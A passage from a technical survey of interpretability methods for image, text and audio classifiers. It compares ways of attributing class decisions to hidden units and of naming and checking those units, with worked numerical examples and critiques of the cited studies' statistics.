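| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
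| Influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation alone did poorly, which is a good reason not to assume that the most active units are behind a decision. The high figures for gradient times activation are weaker evidence than they seem. As Dhamdhere and colleagues point out, removing one unit is a crude way of measuring a gradient, so the two methods tend to fail in the same cases. In the OR network, both would wrongly indicate that neither unit matters.

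Removing several units is a better test. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed image units in order of conductance, the predicted class changed after an average of 3.7 removals, out of 5,484 units. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten removals. Removing the ten units with the highest influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. They don't report this test for gradient times activation, so it doesn't show that conductance is better than that measure, which takes the least computation.

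### Passing relevance back through chosen units

Relevance propagation starts with the score at one class node and divides it among the units in the layer before, in proportion to what each supplied. Those units divide their shares in the same way, and so on back to the input. If unit i sends z(i, j) to unit j, and z(j) is the total that unit j receives, the rule is

relevance passed from j to i = z(i, j) / z(j) × relevance of j

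A unit's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the units after it. In the four-unit network, the relevance of each unit in the last hidden layer is its contribution to the husky logit of 2.5, so the four units have relevances of 2.4, −0.2, 0.3 and 0. An earlier unit that supplied three quarters of unit 1's input would receive 1.8 of unit 1's 2.4.

This basic rule doesn't solve the problem of the two small networks. If we count the bias as one more sender, the AND units get 1 each and the bias gets −1, while in the OR network the bias gets everything and the units get none. In a network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs, the basic rule always gives the same result as gradient times activation. It can also produce huge shares that cancel. For example, if two units send 3 and −2.9, the total is only 0.1, so they get 30 and −29 times the relevance. Practical versions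 therefore modify the rule, often differently for different layers, and the scores depend on those choices.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) restrict this process to chosen units. During the backward pass, they set the relevance of every other unit in the layer to zero, then continue to the input. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the input contributed to the chosen class through the chosen unit, and its values add up to the unit's relevance. Producing it takes about one backward pass.

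They used the method on four channels in a late layer of a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, their activation maps look partly alike, but their relevance differs:

- Channels 7 and 94, which represent round buttons, support "remote control" and oppose "laptop".
- Channel 357, which represents the layout of a keyboard, supports "laptop" and opposes "remote control".
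- Channel 446 has little relevance to either class but is highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard".

An analyst who looked only at activations might merge these channels into one "button" detector and miss that the network uses them to tell the classes apart.

We can also start with a unit and look for the classes that use it. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that the heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark, which they traced to several channels. They removed the 20 most relevant channels in turn and found that these helped the network to recognise the safe but were not decisive. They then searched for other images in which one of these channels, number 361, was highly relevant. It supported the correct class for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, whose photographs often carry similar watermarks. It also helped the network to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads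 of a spider's web, so deleting it would damage legitimate evidence as well as the watermark shortcut.

The same rule links units to units in earlier layers. For a photograph of a bird called a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues examined a channel they labelled "animal on branch". Most of its relevance went back to channels for wood and for colourful feathers, which helps explain how the network builds a more complicated feature.

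### Shapley values for a whole network

For a network with many units, the Shapley value is

value(j) = average over all orders of [V(units before j, plus j) − V(units before j)]

V is the quantity we want to explain, measured with only the listed units in place. It doesn't need a gradient, so it can be a logit, the difference between two logits, or the accuracy on one class.

If removing a unit means setting its activation to zero, the Shapley values of units in the last hidden layer for a logit difference equal their contributions. Each unit adds the same amount regardless of which others are present, so the order in which units are added doesn't matter. For husky against wolf, the four values are 0.6, −0.5, 0 and 0, as before. A different baseline changes them. If unit 1's average activation were 1.5 and removal meant holding it at that average, its value would be 0.3 × (2.0 − 1.5), or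 0.15, because only its activation above the average would count.

An exact calculation is impossible for a large network, since even 20 units have more than two quintillion orders. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimate the values for all 17,216 convolutional units that come before the output layer of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They use accuracy as V and remove a unit by fixing its output at its mean. The procedure is as follows:

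1. Draw a random order and remove units one after another, recording the change in accuracy each time.
2. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, and give the remaining units zero for that order. Removing about a tenth of the units at random ruins the network, so this skips most of the work.
3. Repeat with new orders, keeping a confidence interval for each unit.
4. Continue sampling only the units whose intervals contain the 100th-largest value, since the aim is to identify the top 100 and not to measure every unit precisely.

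In a smaller network, step 4 cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about 11.

Very few units had large values. Removing the top 10 cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random units had no effect. Many of the top 100 are in early layers, where they detect features such as colour and texture, so this ranking mostly identifies units that the whole network depends on.

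To find links to a class, Ghorbani and Zou changed V to the share of that class's images that the network recognises. They also excluded the 20% of units that mattered most for overall accuracy. For the four classes they report (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 units badly damaged recognition of the class without greatly reducing overall accuracy. One of the main units for zebra responds to diagonal stripes. One for dumbbell responds to people with visible arms, probably because such people often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

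Removing the 10 units with the highest Shapley values for "carousel" lowered accuracy on the class to 20%, compared with 64% for the top 10 by conductance. This test favours Shapley values because Ghorbani and Zou computed them in the same way, by removing units and measuring accuracy. They also had only 25 images of each class for scoring and 25 for testing, so each test image accounts for four percentage points of accuracy.

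The method handles redundancy less well than the OR network suggests. If accuracy disappears once a tenth of the units are gone, then on average only about a twentieth of the other units are missing when a removal can still affect accuracy. Two units that duplicate each other would rarely both be removed that early, so both could get low values. A logit difference may fall more gradually than accuracy, and if so, using it would make such pairs easier to detect.

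Negative values can also identify units to remove. Ghorbani and Zou studied a network that classifies faces by gender, scoring each unit by its contribution to accuracy on photographs balanced by gender and race. Removing the units with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, without retraining.

Ghorbani and Zou say that their method takes about as long as conductance, 21 hours compared with 19 on a cluster of 100 machines. But they computed the conductance of each unit separately. The faster version of conductance would need only about 5,000 backward passes for the whole network with 100 images and 50 blends, so it is probably much faster than their method.

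### Linking units to broader categories

ImageNet has classes for individual dog breeds but none for "dog" or "animal". In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) look for units linked to these broader categories, which they take from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings. They use gradients to find the positions in a hidden layer that matter for a category and collect the activations there. They then train a linear classifier to separate these activations from those of other categories and the background. Finally, they estimate each unit's Shapley value for this classifier.

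In a late layer of VGG-19, unit 445 had the highest score for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and ranked among the top ten for "canine". Unit 199 scored highly for both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to car wheels. The "mammal" classifier had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.04 on activations from an early layer and about 0.8 on those from the late layer. So the network develops information about mammals even though nobody trained it on that category.

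However, these scores describe the classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained, which play no part in the network's decisions. Unit 445 may carry information about animals that the later layers ignore. The formula also uses absolute values, so a unit whose activity counts against "dog" can rank as high as one whose activity counts for it.

Wang and colleagues checked the scores by training classifiers on only the highest-ranked units and using those classifiers to locate objects. With the top 20% of units in a layer of VGG-16, the classifier for whole objects located 66.1% of ImageNet objects correctly, slightly more than the 62.6% it located with the top 80%. This is good evidence that the selected units carry the relevant information, but the test can't show that the network uses that information.

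We could link a unit to "dog" through the network's own output by adding up the probabilities of all the dog breeds and explaining the total. Conductance, influence and Shapley values all work with such a total, and their signs would show whether the unit raises or lowers it.

### From single decisions to a whole class

Gradient times activation, conductance and relevance each explain one decision, so describing a class requires averaging their values over many images of that class. A unit's average conductance is its share of the average change in the class score from the baseline. Likewise, averaging a unit's Shapley values over images gives exactly its Shapley value for the average score.

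Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether such averages identify units that are typical of a class. They took four sets of five ImageNet classes, scored the units on about 30 images per class, and kept the units with the highest combined scores for any class. They then trained a simple classifier on only those units. With five units, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for influence and 47% for activation alone. With 20 units, conductance reached 88% and gradient times activation 84%, so the choice between these two methods matters mainly when the explanation has to use few units.

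Leino and colleagues ranked the units in a late layer of VGG-16 in two ways, separately for each image and by the average over the class. When they switched units off in ranked order, the class score fell almost as quickly with the average ranking as with the per-image rankings, which suggests that images of a class tend to depend on the same units. When they did the same with pixels, the average ranking was clearly worse, as expected when the object's position varies between images.

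An average can still hide a unit that supports the class in some images and opposes it in others. If a unit adds 2 to the score for half the images and subtracts 2 for the rest, its average is zero. In the review classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues checked the sign of each unit's conductance on about 4,000 sentences and found that very few of the 256 units changed sign, so averages are fairly safe there. For other networks, it helps to report how often a unit supports the class along with its average score.

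### What a more recent Shapley analysis adds

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extend Shapley values to outputs made up of many numbers. V can then be a list with one entry per class, so a single set of removals gives each unit's value for every class. This is much more convenient than repeating the procedure for each class, as Ghorbani and Zou did.

In handwritten-digit classifiers with one hidden layer, researchers measured how much each hidden unit added to the accuracy on each digit. The classifiers used similar units to recognise digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9. They used the most units for 9 and the fewest for 1. Some units raised accuracy on one digit but lowered it on another, especially in networks trained without regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small.

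Regularisation also affected how many units the networks relied on. In networks with 200 hidden units, removing the 40 most important ones reduced accuracy to chance if training had included the penalty, but only to 50% if it hadn't. Two networks with similar accuracy may therefore differ in how well a short list of units explains them.

In networks with up to 50 units and no penalty, a unit's average weight size had almost no correlation with its Shapley value, but the correlation was high with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found that large weights and important ones only partly overlapped, though they studied single connections rather than units.

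Analysing larger models still takes a lot of computation. Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model, treating each of its 256 experts (large blocks of units that the model switches between) as one player. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one graphics processor. Treating blocks as players makes the calculation feasible, but the results no longer measure the contributions of single units. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values can't show whether two units depend on each other or duplicate each other, a problem that the AND and OR networks illustrate. Their framework can measure pairs of units, but they leave that for later work.

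### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Cost | Baseline | Redundant units | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | One forward and one backward pass per input | Zero activation, by implication | Misses them | One decision, or a class by averaging |
| Influence | One forward and one backward pass per input | None, but depends on the inputs chosen | Misses them wherever the slope is flat | Sensitivity for one input or a class |
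| Conductance | About 50 forward and backward passes per input | A chosen input, such as a black image | Divides the credit along one path | One decision, or a class by averaging |
| Relevance through chosen units | About one backward pass per choice of units | None stated, but depends on the rules | Misses them with the basic rule | One decision, or a class by averaging |
| Shapley values | From thousands to many millions of forward passes | Zero or mean activation | Divides the credit over all orders | One decision or a class, depending on V |
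| HINT | Minutes on one graphics processor, plus preparing the data | Randomised activations | Divides the credit within the new classifier | A category, through a separate classifier |

A sensible compromise for a single decision is to use conductance on the difference between two logits to find about ten candidate units, then calculate their Shapley values exactly. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, so this takes 1,024 forward passes, which also give the interaction between every pair. Gradient times activation is a riskier way to choose the candidates because it can leave out both members of a redundant pair. Even with conductance, a candidate may have a duplicate outside the list, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a longer list if a unit that looked important gets a surprisingly low value.

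## Naming the linked units and checking the names

The measures described so far produce a short list of units that matter for a class, but identify them only by number. Knowing that unit 1 adds 2.4 to the husky score is much more helpful if we also know that unit 1 responds to snow. To name a unit, we look for a concept that is present in the inputs that activate it most and absent from those that activate it least. We then test the name on inputs we didn't use to choose it.

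### Matching a unit to labelled regions or to words

Network Dissection, the method Zhou, Bau and colleagues used in 2017, uses images in which people have outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each image, it finds the positions where a unit is strongly active and measures their overlap with each labelled region. The score is the overlap divided by the total area the two cover. If a unit is strongly active over 300 pixels, snow covers 500, and 200 of these pixels are shared, the total area is 600 pixels and the score for snow is 0.33. The unit is named after the concept that scores highest over the whole collection.

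This score falls if the unit misses snow or is active where there is none. The method can only give names that appear among the labels, and outlining regions by hand is slow. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a later version used a segmentation model to do the outlining, which still limited the names to what that model could recognise.

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) names units without needing outlines. It uses CLIP, a model trained to judge how well text matches an image. CLIP scores every image in a collection against every word in a list, and the method picks the word whose scores best follow the unit's activations across the images. This is quick and works with any set of images. However, CLIP's mistakes can cause wrong names, and CLIP is itself a neural network that is hard to inspect. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) add in *On the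 Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* that the method can miss simpler concepts, such as by returning "zebra" where "stripe" would be right.

### Concept induction, step by step

Concept induction replaces CLIP with a search based on formal logic. Given some positive examples, some negative examples and a store of background knowledge, it looks for a description that fits the positives and not the negatives. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, used it on a version of ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and street, with about 86% accuracy. The network's last hidden layer has 64 units. The procedure for each unit was as follows:

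1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and find the unit's highest activation.
2. Put photographs that reach at least 80% of that maximum in the positive set and those at 20% or less in the negative set. Leave out the rest.
3. Take the list of objects in each photograph, which comes with the dataset (ADE20K), and match the objects to a hierarchy of about two million categories derived from Wikipedia.
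4. Search for an expression that covers the positive set and not the negative set. It can be one category, such as "crosswalk", or a combination, such as "mountain and bushes".
5. Collect new images by searching Google for the expression.
6. Run 80% of the new images through the network. If at least 80% of these activate the unit, the name counts as confirmed.
7. Use the remaining images to test whether the unit's activations are higher than on images found for other units' names.

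The classifier never receives the object labels, which are used only to name the units. An advantage of the logical search is that anyone can check why it chose a name by looking up which photographs fit the expression.

The search ranks expressions by their coverage:

coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that don't fit) / (all positives and negatives)

High coverage can mislead if the negative set is much larger than the positive set. Suppose 10 photographs activate a unit strongly and 990 activate it weakly. An expression that fits none of the 1,000 correctly excludes all 990 negatives and scores 0.99, although it describes none of the photographs that activate the unit strongly. Checking the name on new images is therefore essential.

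Step 7 uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two groups without assuming that their values follow a bell curve. In effect, it pairs every target image (one found for the unit's own name) with every non-target image and counts how often the target image has the higher activation. For instance, if three target images have activations of 5, 4 and 1 and three non-target images have 2, 0.5 and 0, the target image is higher in 8 of the 9 pairs. If the name had nothing to do with the unit, we would expect the target image to be higher in about half the pairs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the name made no difference, and Dalal and colleagues required it to be below 0.05.

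### Which names passed

The procedure worked well for unit 1. The search returned the name "crosswalk", and 165 of the 186 new crosswalk images (88.7%) activated the unit, compared with 28.9% of images found for other names. In the final test, 43 of 47 crosswalk images activated it. Their mean activation was 4.17, compared with 0.67 for the others.

Many of the crosswalk images that didn't activate unit 1 were computer drawings, and one showed mostly sky and a sign. Some of the other images that activated it showed roads with bushes beside them. "Bushes" was also among the search's top three answers for this unit, and 48% of the images found for "bushes" activated it. So unit 1 may respond to several things found on streets, with crosswalks the most effective. Some of the street scenes found for other names may also have contained crosswalks, which would make the unit look less accurate than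 it is.

Of the 64 units, 14 did not activate on any photograph, and 20 of the other 50 received a confirmed name. These names included "skyscraper", "nightstand" (as "night_table") and "open fireplace and coffee table". All but one of the 20 then passed the Mann–Whitney test. The exception was unit 0, "building", which activated on 81% of building images but also on 73% of the others.

Coverage was a poor guide to which names would be confirmed. Unit 60's name, "paper towels and jar", had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the new images found for it activated the unit. The name "fire hydrant" had a coverage of 0.990 for unit 20, but only 6% of fire hydrant images activated that unit, compared with 13% of other images.

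A name was apparently confirmed if the unit's activation was above zero on at least 80% of the images, which is a weaker standard than the paper's tables state. The tables define activating a unit as exceeding 80% of its maximum, but their percentages match those given elsewhere in the paper for any activation above zero.

Dalal and colleagues also named the same units with CLIP-Dissect and with GPT-4, a language model. CLIP-Dissect chose names from 20,000 common English words. They gave GPT-4 the object labels of the photographs in the positive set and of one negative photograph per class, and it suggested what distinguished the two groups.

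| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a confirmed name | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different names among them | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Units that also passed the Mann–Whitney test | 19 | 8 | 25 |

Dalal and colleagues consider concept induction the best of the three because it produced the most distinct names, but GPT-4 named more units, so the ranking depends on whether one counts distinct names or named units. GPT-4's names were mostly scenes, such as "bathroom", "kitchen" and "living room", and many repeated the classes the network was trained to recognise. Such a name may well be accurate, but saying that a unit for bathrooms supports the class "bathroom" explains little. Concept induction gave names such as "tap and toilet" (the original has "crapper" for "toilet"), which give more detail about what might be in the picture, though a unit with that name could still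 respond to bathrooms in general.

In a second comparison, Dalal and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each proposed concept to detect it from the activations of all 64 units in the layer. Average accuracy was about 92% for the concepts from concept induction and from CLIP-Dissect, and 88% for those from GPT-4. This shows that the layer carries information about the concepts, but not that any one unit is correctly named.

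### Why a good name can still mislead

A unit that responds to nearly every crosswalk can still be a poor crosswalk detector. Suppose a unit fires, meaning that its activation exceeds some threshold, on 90% of images with a crosswalk and on 30% of others. These figures are close to those for unit 1. Suppose also that 5% of images show a crosswalk. In 1,000 images:

- 50 show a crosswalk, and the unit fires on 45 of them
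- 950 show none, and the unit fires on 285 of them

So the image shows a crosswalk in only 45 of the unit's 330 firings, or about 14%. The unit is still informative, since a crosswalk is almost three times as likely as usual when it fires. But anyone who took each firing to mean "the network has detected a crosswalk" would be wrong about six times out of seven. If half of all images showed crosswalks, 75% of the firings would be correct, so whether the unit is a good detector depends on how common crosswalks are in the images.

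The Mann–Whitney test doesn't catch this problem. Unit 43, named "central reservation" (the strip between two sides of a highway), passed easily because its mean activation was twice as high on target images as on non-target images, yet it was active on 85% of the non-target images. With enough images, the test can also detect a difference too small to matter. The unit named "slope" passed with a mean activation of 1.59 on images of slopes and 1.37 on the rest.

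Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, attach an error margin to each unit's name. The error margin is the percentage of images without the named concept that still activate the unit above a given threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error margin. For the crosswalk unit, the margin was 28% for any activation, 6.8% for activations above a fifth of the unit's maximum and 1.5% for those above two fifths.

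Dalal and colleagues then interpret the error margin as the chance that a detection is wrong, which is a different quantity. One unit, named "buffet", had an error margin of 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of its maximum. They conclude that when the unit passes this threshold, its detection of a buffet is wrong at most about 12.4% of the time. But if 5% of images show a buffet, and the unit fires on all of those and on 12.4% of the rest, 1,000 images would give 50 correct firings and about 118 false ones. About 70% of the detections would then be wrong. Their public tool, ConceptLens, displays error margins beside the concepts detected in an uploaded photograph and treats a low percentage as high confidence, so its users could easily make the same mistake.

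To correct the figure, we need to know how common the concept is and how often the unit passes the threshold when the concept is present. For the higher thresholds, the papers give only the error margins. Suppose crosswalks appear in 5% of images, half of those images raise unit 1 above two fifths of its maximum, and the error margin is 1.5%. Then about 63% of these stronger firings would come from images with crosswalks. That is far better than 14%, but the higher threshold would miss half of the crosswalk images.

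That improvement may not carry over to other images. Dalal and colleagues calculated the error margins on images from Google and then checked them on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, to which crowd workers had added missing labels. At two fifths of the unit's maximum activation, the error margin for "crosswalk" rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, which would cut the share of correct firings from 63% to about 21%. The margin for "buffet" rose from 12.4% to 25.8%.

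Dalal and colleagues conclude that the error margins hold on the new photographs. They mostly do at low thresholds, but they are least dependable at high ones, where the errors are lowest. With a threshold of zero, the error was higher on ADE20K for only 5 of the 33 concepts tested. At 60% of the maximum activation, it was higher for 18 of the 33, although most of these errors were still below 3%. The overall test at that threshold gave a p-value of 0.058, just short of the standard they had set.

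Requiring several units to fire together reduces false positives more reliably. Of the four units that responded to skyscrapers, unit 22 was active on 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of other images. All four were active together on 81% of skyscraper images and only 13% of others. If 5% of images show a skyscraper, the share of firings that are correct rises from about 9% for unit 22 alone to 25% for all four together. On ADE20K, only 3% of photographs without a skyscraper activated all four. This fits distributed coding, in which several units represent a concept together.

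### Which descriptions people preferred

A name can pass these tests without being helpful to a person. Dalal and colleagues had crowd workers compare descriptions produced by people, GPT-4 and concept induction. Each question showed two sets of eight photographs, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, and two lists of seven concepts describing how the first set differed from the second. Participants chose the more accurate list. The analysis covered 45 pairs of scenes and the answers of 265 participants.

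| Comparison | Preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| People and concept induction | People | 83% |
| People and GPT-4 | People | 69% |
| GPT-4 and concept induction | GPT-4 | 63% |

The results varied between scenes. GPT-4's list for the bakery beat the human one by 63 votes to 21, perhaps because the human list included "women", which doesn't help to identify a bakery. The concept induction list included objects in the photographs but didn't identify the scene as a bakery. For a beauty salon, GPT-4 included "public transport", possibly because the object labels contained words such as "tramcar" alongside "swivel chair" and "armchair". Concept induction won that comparison by 66 to 22.

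These lists described differences between sets of photographs, not hidden units, so the study doesn't show that people would prefer GPT-4's names for units. It does suggest why they might, since people seem to like a word for the whole scene, which GPT-4 tends to provide, while concept induction lists things in the picture. That preference can be unhelpful for explaining a network, because a pleasing scene name may hide that a unit responds only to taps. Finding out whether people understand descriptions of units at all requires tests of understanding rather than preference.

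### The same method on other data

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with SUN2012, another collection of labelled scenes, and a different network, InceptionV3. They confirmed names for 32 of its 64 units, and 29 of these passed the Mann–Whitney test. The corresponding figures for ADE20K are 20 and 19. They compare their 32 confirmed names with the 19 for ADE20K that passed both checks, rather than with the 20 that were confirmed.

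Half of the units is a good result, but there were fewer distinct names. Six of the 32 units were named "snowy mountain" and a seventh "snow and mountain", and snowy mountains are one of the network's ten classes. Another unit, named "broccoli and cheese", passed both checks, although a scene classifier is unlikely to need a detector for that combination. The unit may respond to food or to something else that such pictures share. The test had little chance of revealing a broader meaning, because the comparison images came from searches for the other units' names and probably few of them showed food.

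*Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data* (2025) studies a network that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The network has 64 units in its last hidden layer and is 90% accurate. Das, Dalal and Hitzler found words typical of the articles that activated a unit strongly but uncommon in those that activated it weakly, rather than searching a hierarchy of categories. They matched these words to nouns in WordNet and asked GPT-4 to write 20 sentences containing the concepts and 20 without them.

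Eleven units were excluded because they never activated or their words matched no noun. Tests on half of the sentences confirmed names for 31 of the remaining 53 units. On the other half, 25 of the 31 again reached the 80% threshold, and 23 of those passed the Mann–Whitney test. For 20 of the 25, the z-score was the most extreme possible with ten sentences on each side, meaning that all ten sentences with the concept activated the unit more than any of the ten without it.

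The separation is impressive, but the names are nearly the same as the classes. Seven of the 25 units were given some version of "Iraq, Baghdad, Gaza Strip", seven were given sporting terms, and six were given "software" with related words. A unit that responded to world news in general would also be active for sentences about Baghdad and inactive for sentences about software or football. Testing whether it responds to Iraq in particular would require comparing sentences about Baghdad with sentences about other world news, such as an election in Brazil.

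Sound is harder because recordings don't come with a list of objects. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, cut recordings into three-second clips and calculated acoustic measurements for each one. For each measurement, they gave one tag to the lowest quarter of clips and another to the highest quarter. For example, the quietest clips were tagged "soft" and the loudest "loud", while those in between received neither tag. Concept induction then combined the tags into names such as "noisy and soft". The tags are approximate. "Bright", for instance, means that the average frequency is high, but a listener might not call the sound bright.

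The two classifiers, one for five musical genres and one for five instruments, each had 32 units in the last hidden layer. In the genre classifier, 9 units had confirmed names, and 7 of those passed the Mann–Whitney test. Of the 28 units that were ever active in the instrument classifier, 10 had confirmed names, and 9 of those passed.

| Study | Task | Units | Confirmed | Also passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
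| Dalal and colleagues | Scenes, ADE20K | 64 | 20 | 19 |
| Sen Sarma and colleagues | Scenes, SUN2012 | 64 | 32 | 29 |
| Das and colleagues | News topics | 64 | 31 | 23 |
| Das and Hitzler | Musical genres | 32 | 9 | 7 |
| Das and Hitzler | Instruments | 32 | 10 | 9 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The audio study counted a unit as activated only above 60% of its maximum, but it accepted a name if half of the matching clips exceeded that level. It also used only ten matching clips per unit for confirmation, so one clip could decide the result. Still, the table shows that more than half of the units in each network had no name that passed both checks.

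### Names for textures and backgrounds

All of these studies examined only the last hidden layer, but *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* examines layers at three depths in four kinds of convolutional network, using five collections of farming images. To show how informative a background can be, it cites earlier work in which a model using only eight background pixels correctly identified 49% of images in a well-known collection of plant photographs, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

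The images have no object labels, and a patch of background may contain no nameable object. The researchers therefore described patches from five positions in each image by numerical measurements of edges, texture and other visual properties, and used concept induction to search for combinations of these measurements that matched a unit's activity. They checked each pairing of a unit and a feature on held-out images with the Mann–Whitney test. They also used Cliff's delta, which measures the size of a difference, to guard against differences that are statistically detectable but tiny. Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the target image has the higher activation minus the share in which it has the lower one. In the earlier example with nine pairs, it would be 8/9 − 1/9, or 0.78.

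Of 48,013 pairings, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 2,400 passes, even without the size requirement, so most of the 13,164 probably reflect real associations. The pass rate averaged 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones. Measurements of edges and texture suit layers that detect those features, while a deep unit that responds to a whole leaf may have no match among them. The difference therefore doesn't show that units in middle layers are easier to name in general. With object names, the deeper layers might well have had a higher pass rate.

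The pass rate was also a poor indicator of how much a network relied on background. It was highest for sugarcane (40.5%), where earlier tests had found moderate reliance, and lowest for cassava (19.2%), where they had found high reliance.

### Discarding names that fail

Most naming methods give every unit a name, even if the unit responds to nothing in particular. Ji and colleagues add a check before and after the naming step:

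1. Select: compare the activation that only the top 1% of images exceed with the unit's median activation. If the ratio is low, the unit has no clear preference, so leave it unnamed. Otherwise, keep the 20 images that activate it most.
2. Hypothesize: crop those images to the most active region and sort the crops into groups of similar ones. Use CLIP to propose two concepts for each group, so that a polysemantic unit can receive several names.
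3. Verify: have an image generator make new pictures of each concept and measure how many of them strongly activate the unit.

In ResNet-18, for example, the method proposed two names for unit 162, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of small round beards activated the unit only 26% of the time, compared with 98% for pictures of a curly dense coat, so the beard name was probably wrong.

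In the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, pictures of the concept the method assigned to a unit activated that unit 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. The comparison is not quite fair, because the method appears to discard names that score badly on the same measure used to compare the methods. Results for the output class nodes, where the correct names are known, support this suspicion, because CLIP-Dissect did about as well there. The main gain therefore probably comes from rejecting bad names rather than proposing better ones, which is still useful because a missing name does less harm than a false one.

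Generated pictures avoid two problems with web searches, which can return drawings or irrelevant results and can't easily find unusual combinations. But a generator asked for a crosswalk will usually add a road, buildings and perhaps cars, so the unit may be responding to those. A stricter check would use pairs of pictures that differ only in the crosswalk. Testing with generated pictures also shows only whether the concept activates the unit, not what else does, so it doesn't solve the false-positive problem.

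### Units that respond to an absence

A unit can also be active because something is missing. Suppose a unit has a positive bias and a large negative weight from an earlier unit that detects snow. It will be active on pictures of kitchens, beaches and forests, and it will switch off when there is snow. The pictures that activate it most would be misleading, since they have nothing in common except the lack of snow. CLIP-Dissect would name the unit after whatever happened to be frequent in them, perhaps "indoor".

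Concept induction can handle this case if the search allows "not". Das and Hitzler found a unit in their genre classifier that they named "bright and not rich", where "rich" means the sound is spread over a wide range of frequencies. The unit was strongly active on 60% of matching clips and 10% of others, and the difference was significant in a Mann–Whitney test. The "not rich" part of the name is worth checking separately, for instance by comparing the unit's activation on bright sounds that are rich with its activation on bright sounds that are not.

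In the ADE20K network, "dishcloth and toaster" images activated unit 6 only 16% of the time, while other images did so 39% of the time. The unit is most likely misnamed. But if new pictures of a concept reliably lower a unit's activation, the concept may switch the unit off, so it is worth testing for differences in both directions.

### Naming a unit from a list of classes

A language model can also suggest a name from the classes alone. We average the unit's activation over the images of each class, list the classes with the highest and lowest averages, and ask the language model what the first list has that the second lacks. This needs no labelled objects or vision-language model. Including the low list also lets the language model name the unit for something missing from the high-average classes.

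The name can only be as precise as the classes allow. Given the five classes related to the airplane unit in the VGG-16 scene network, a language model could reasonably answer "airport" instead of "airplane". Determining which is right would require images of airplanes away from airports and of airports without airplanes. If a classifier had only ten classes, many units would produce the same two lists and get the same name.

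The lists come from activations, not output weights, because names based on the weights would describe which classes a unit supports rather than what it responds to.

### Joining names to predictions

An explanation of a decision has to connect the named units with the class. Dalal and colleagues mention a method that Guan and colleagues proposed in 2024 for explaining scene classifiers' predictions. It takes the core concepts of each scene from ConceptNet, a large graph of general knowledge, and uses them to interpret the network's units. For a bedroom, the core concepts might include a bed and a pillow. If the units with those names are active when the classifier outputs "bedroom", we can point to them as likely evidence. If the active units have names like "skyscraper" instead, either some names are wrong or the classifier is using something unexpected.

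Knowledge from ConceptNet makes an explanation easier to follow, and it can show that an important concept is missing from the list. But it doesn't describe how the network recognizes a bedroom. For example, a unit named "pillow" may be active on a photograph of a bedroom and still have a negative weight to "bedroom".

A confirmed name therefore doesn't show that the unit affects the class. Das and colleagues conclude from their tests that the concepts activate units and so influence the network's output, but they tested only the activation. The confirmed names in the image and audio studies don't show an effect on the class either. Two units in the ADE20K network are named "skyscraper", and we can't tell from the name whether both support that class or one of them mainly helps to recognise "building facade". Achtibat and colleagues found this kind of difference among channels that all responded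 to buttons and keys.

Linking units to classes takes little work in the last hidden layer. The ADE20K network has 64 units and ten classes, so there are only 640 output weights to centre and multiply by the activations. For one photograph, we could then write that unit 1 was strongly active, that "crosswalks" is the best-supported name for what activates it, and that it added a certain amount to "street" compared with "highway". The first claim is an observation, the second rests on tests with new images, and the third follows from the weights. Ablation can show whether the answer would have changed without the unit.

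## Checking a link by removing units

To test whether a class depends on a unit, we can remove the unit, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. Shapley values average over many such removals. Checking a single claim, such as "the husky class depends on unit 1", takes far fewer, but it requires a fair comparison, because removing almost any active unit changes the output in some way.

### The procedure

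1. Using one set of inputs, rank the units by their link to the class, for example by mean contribution or conductance.
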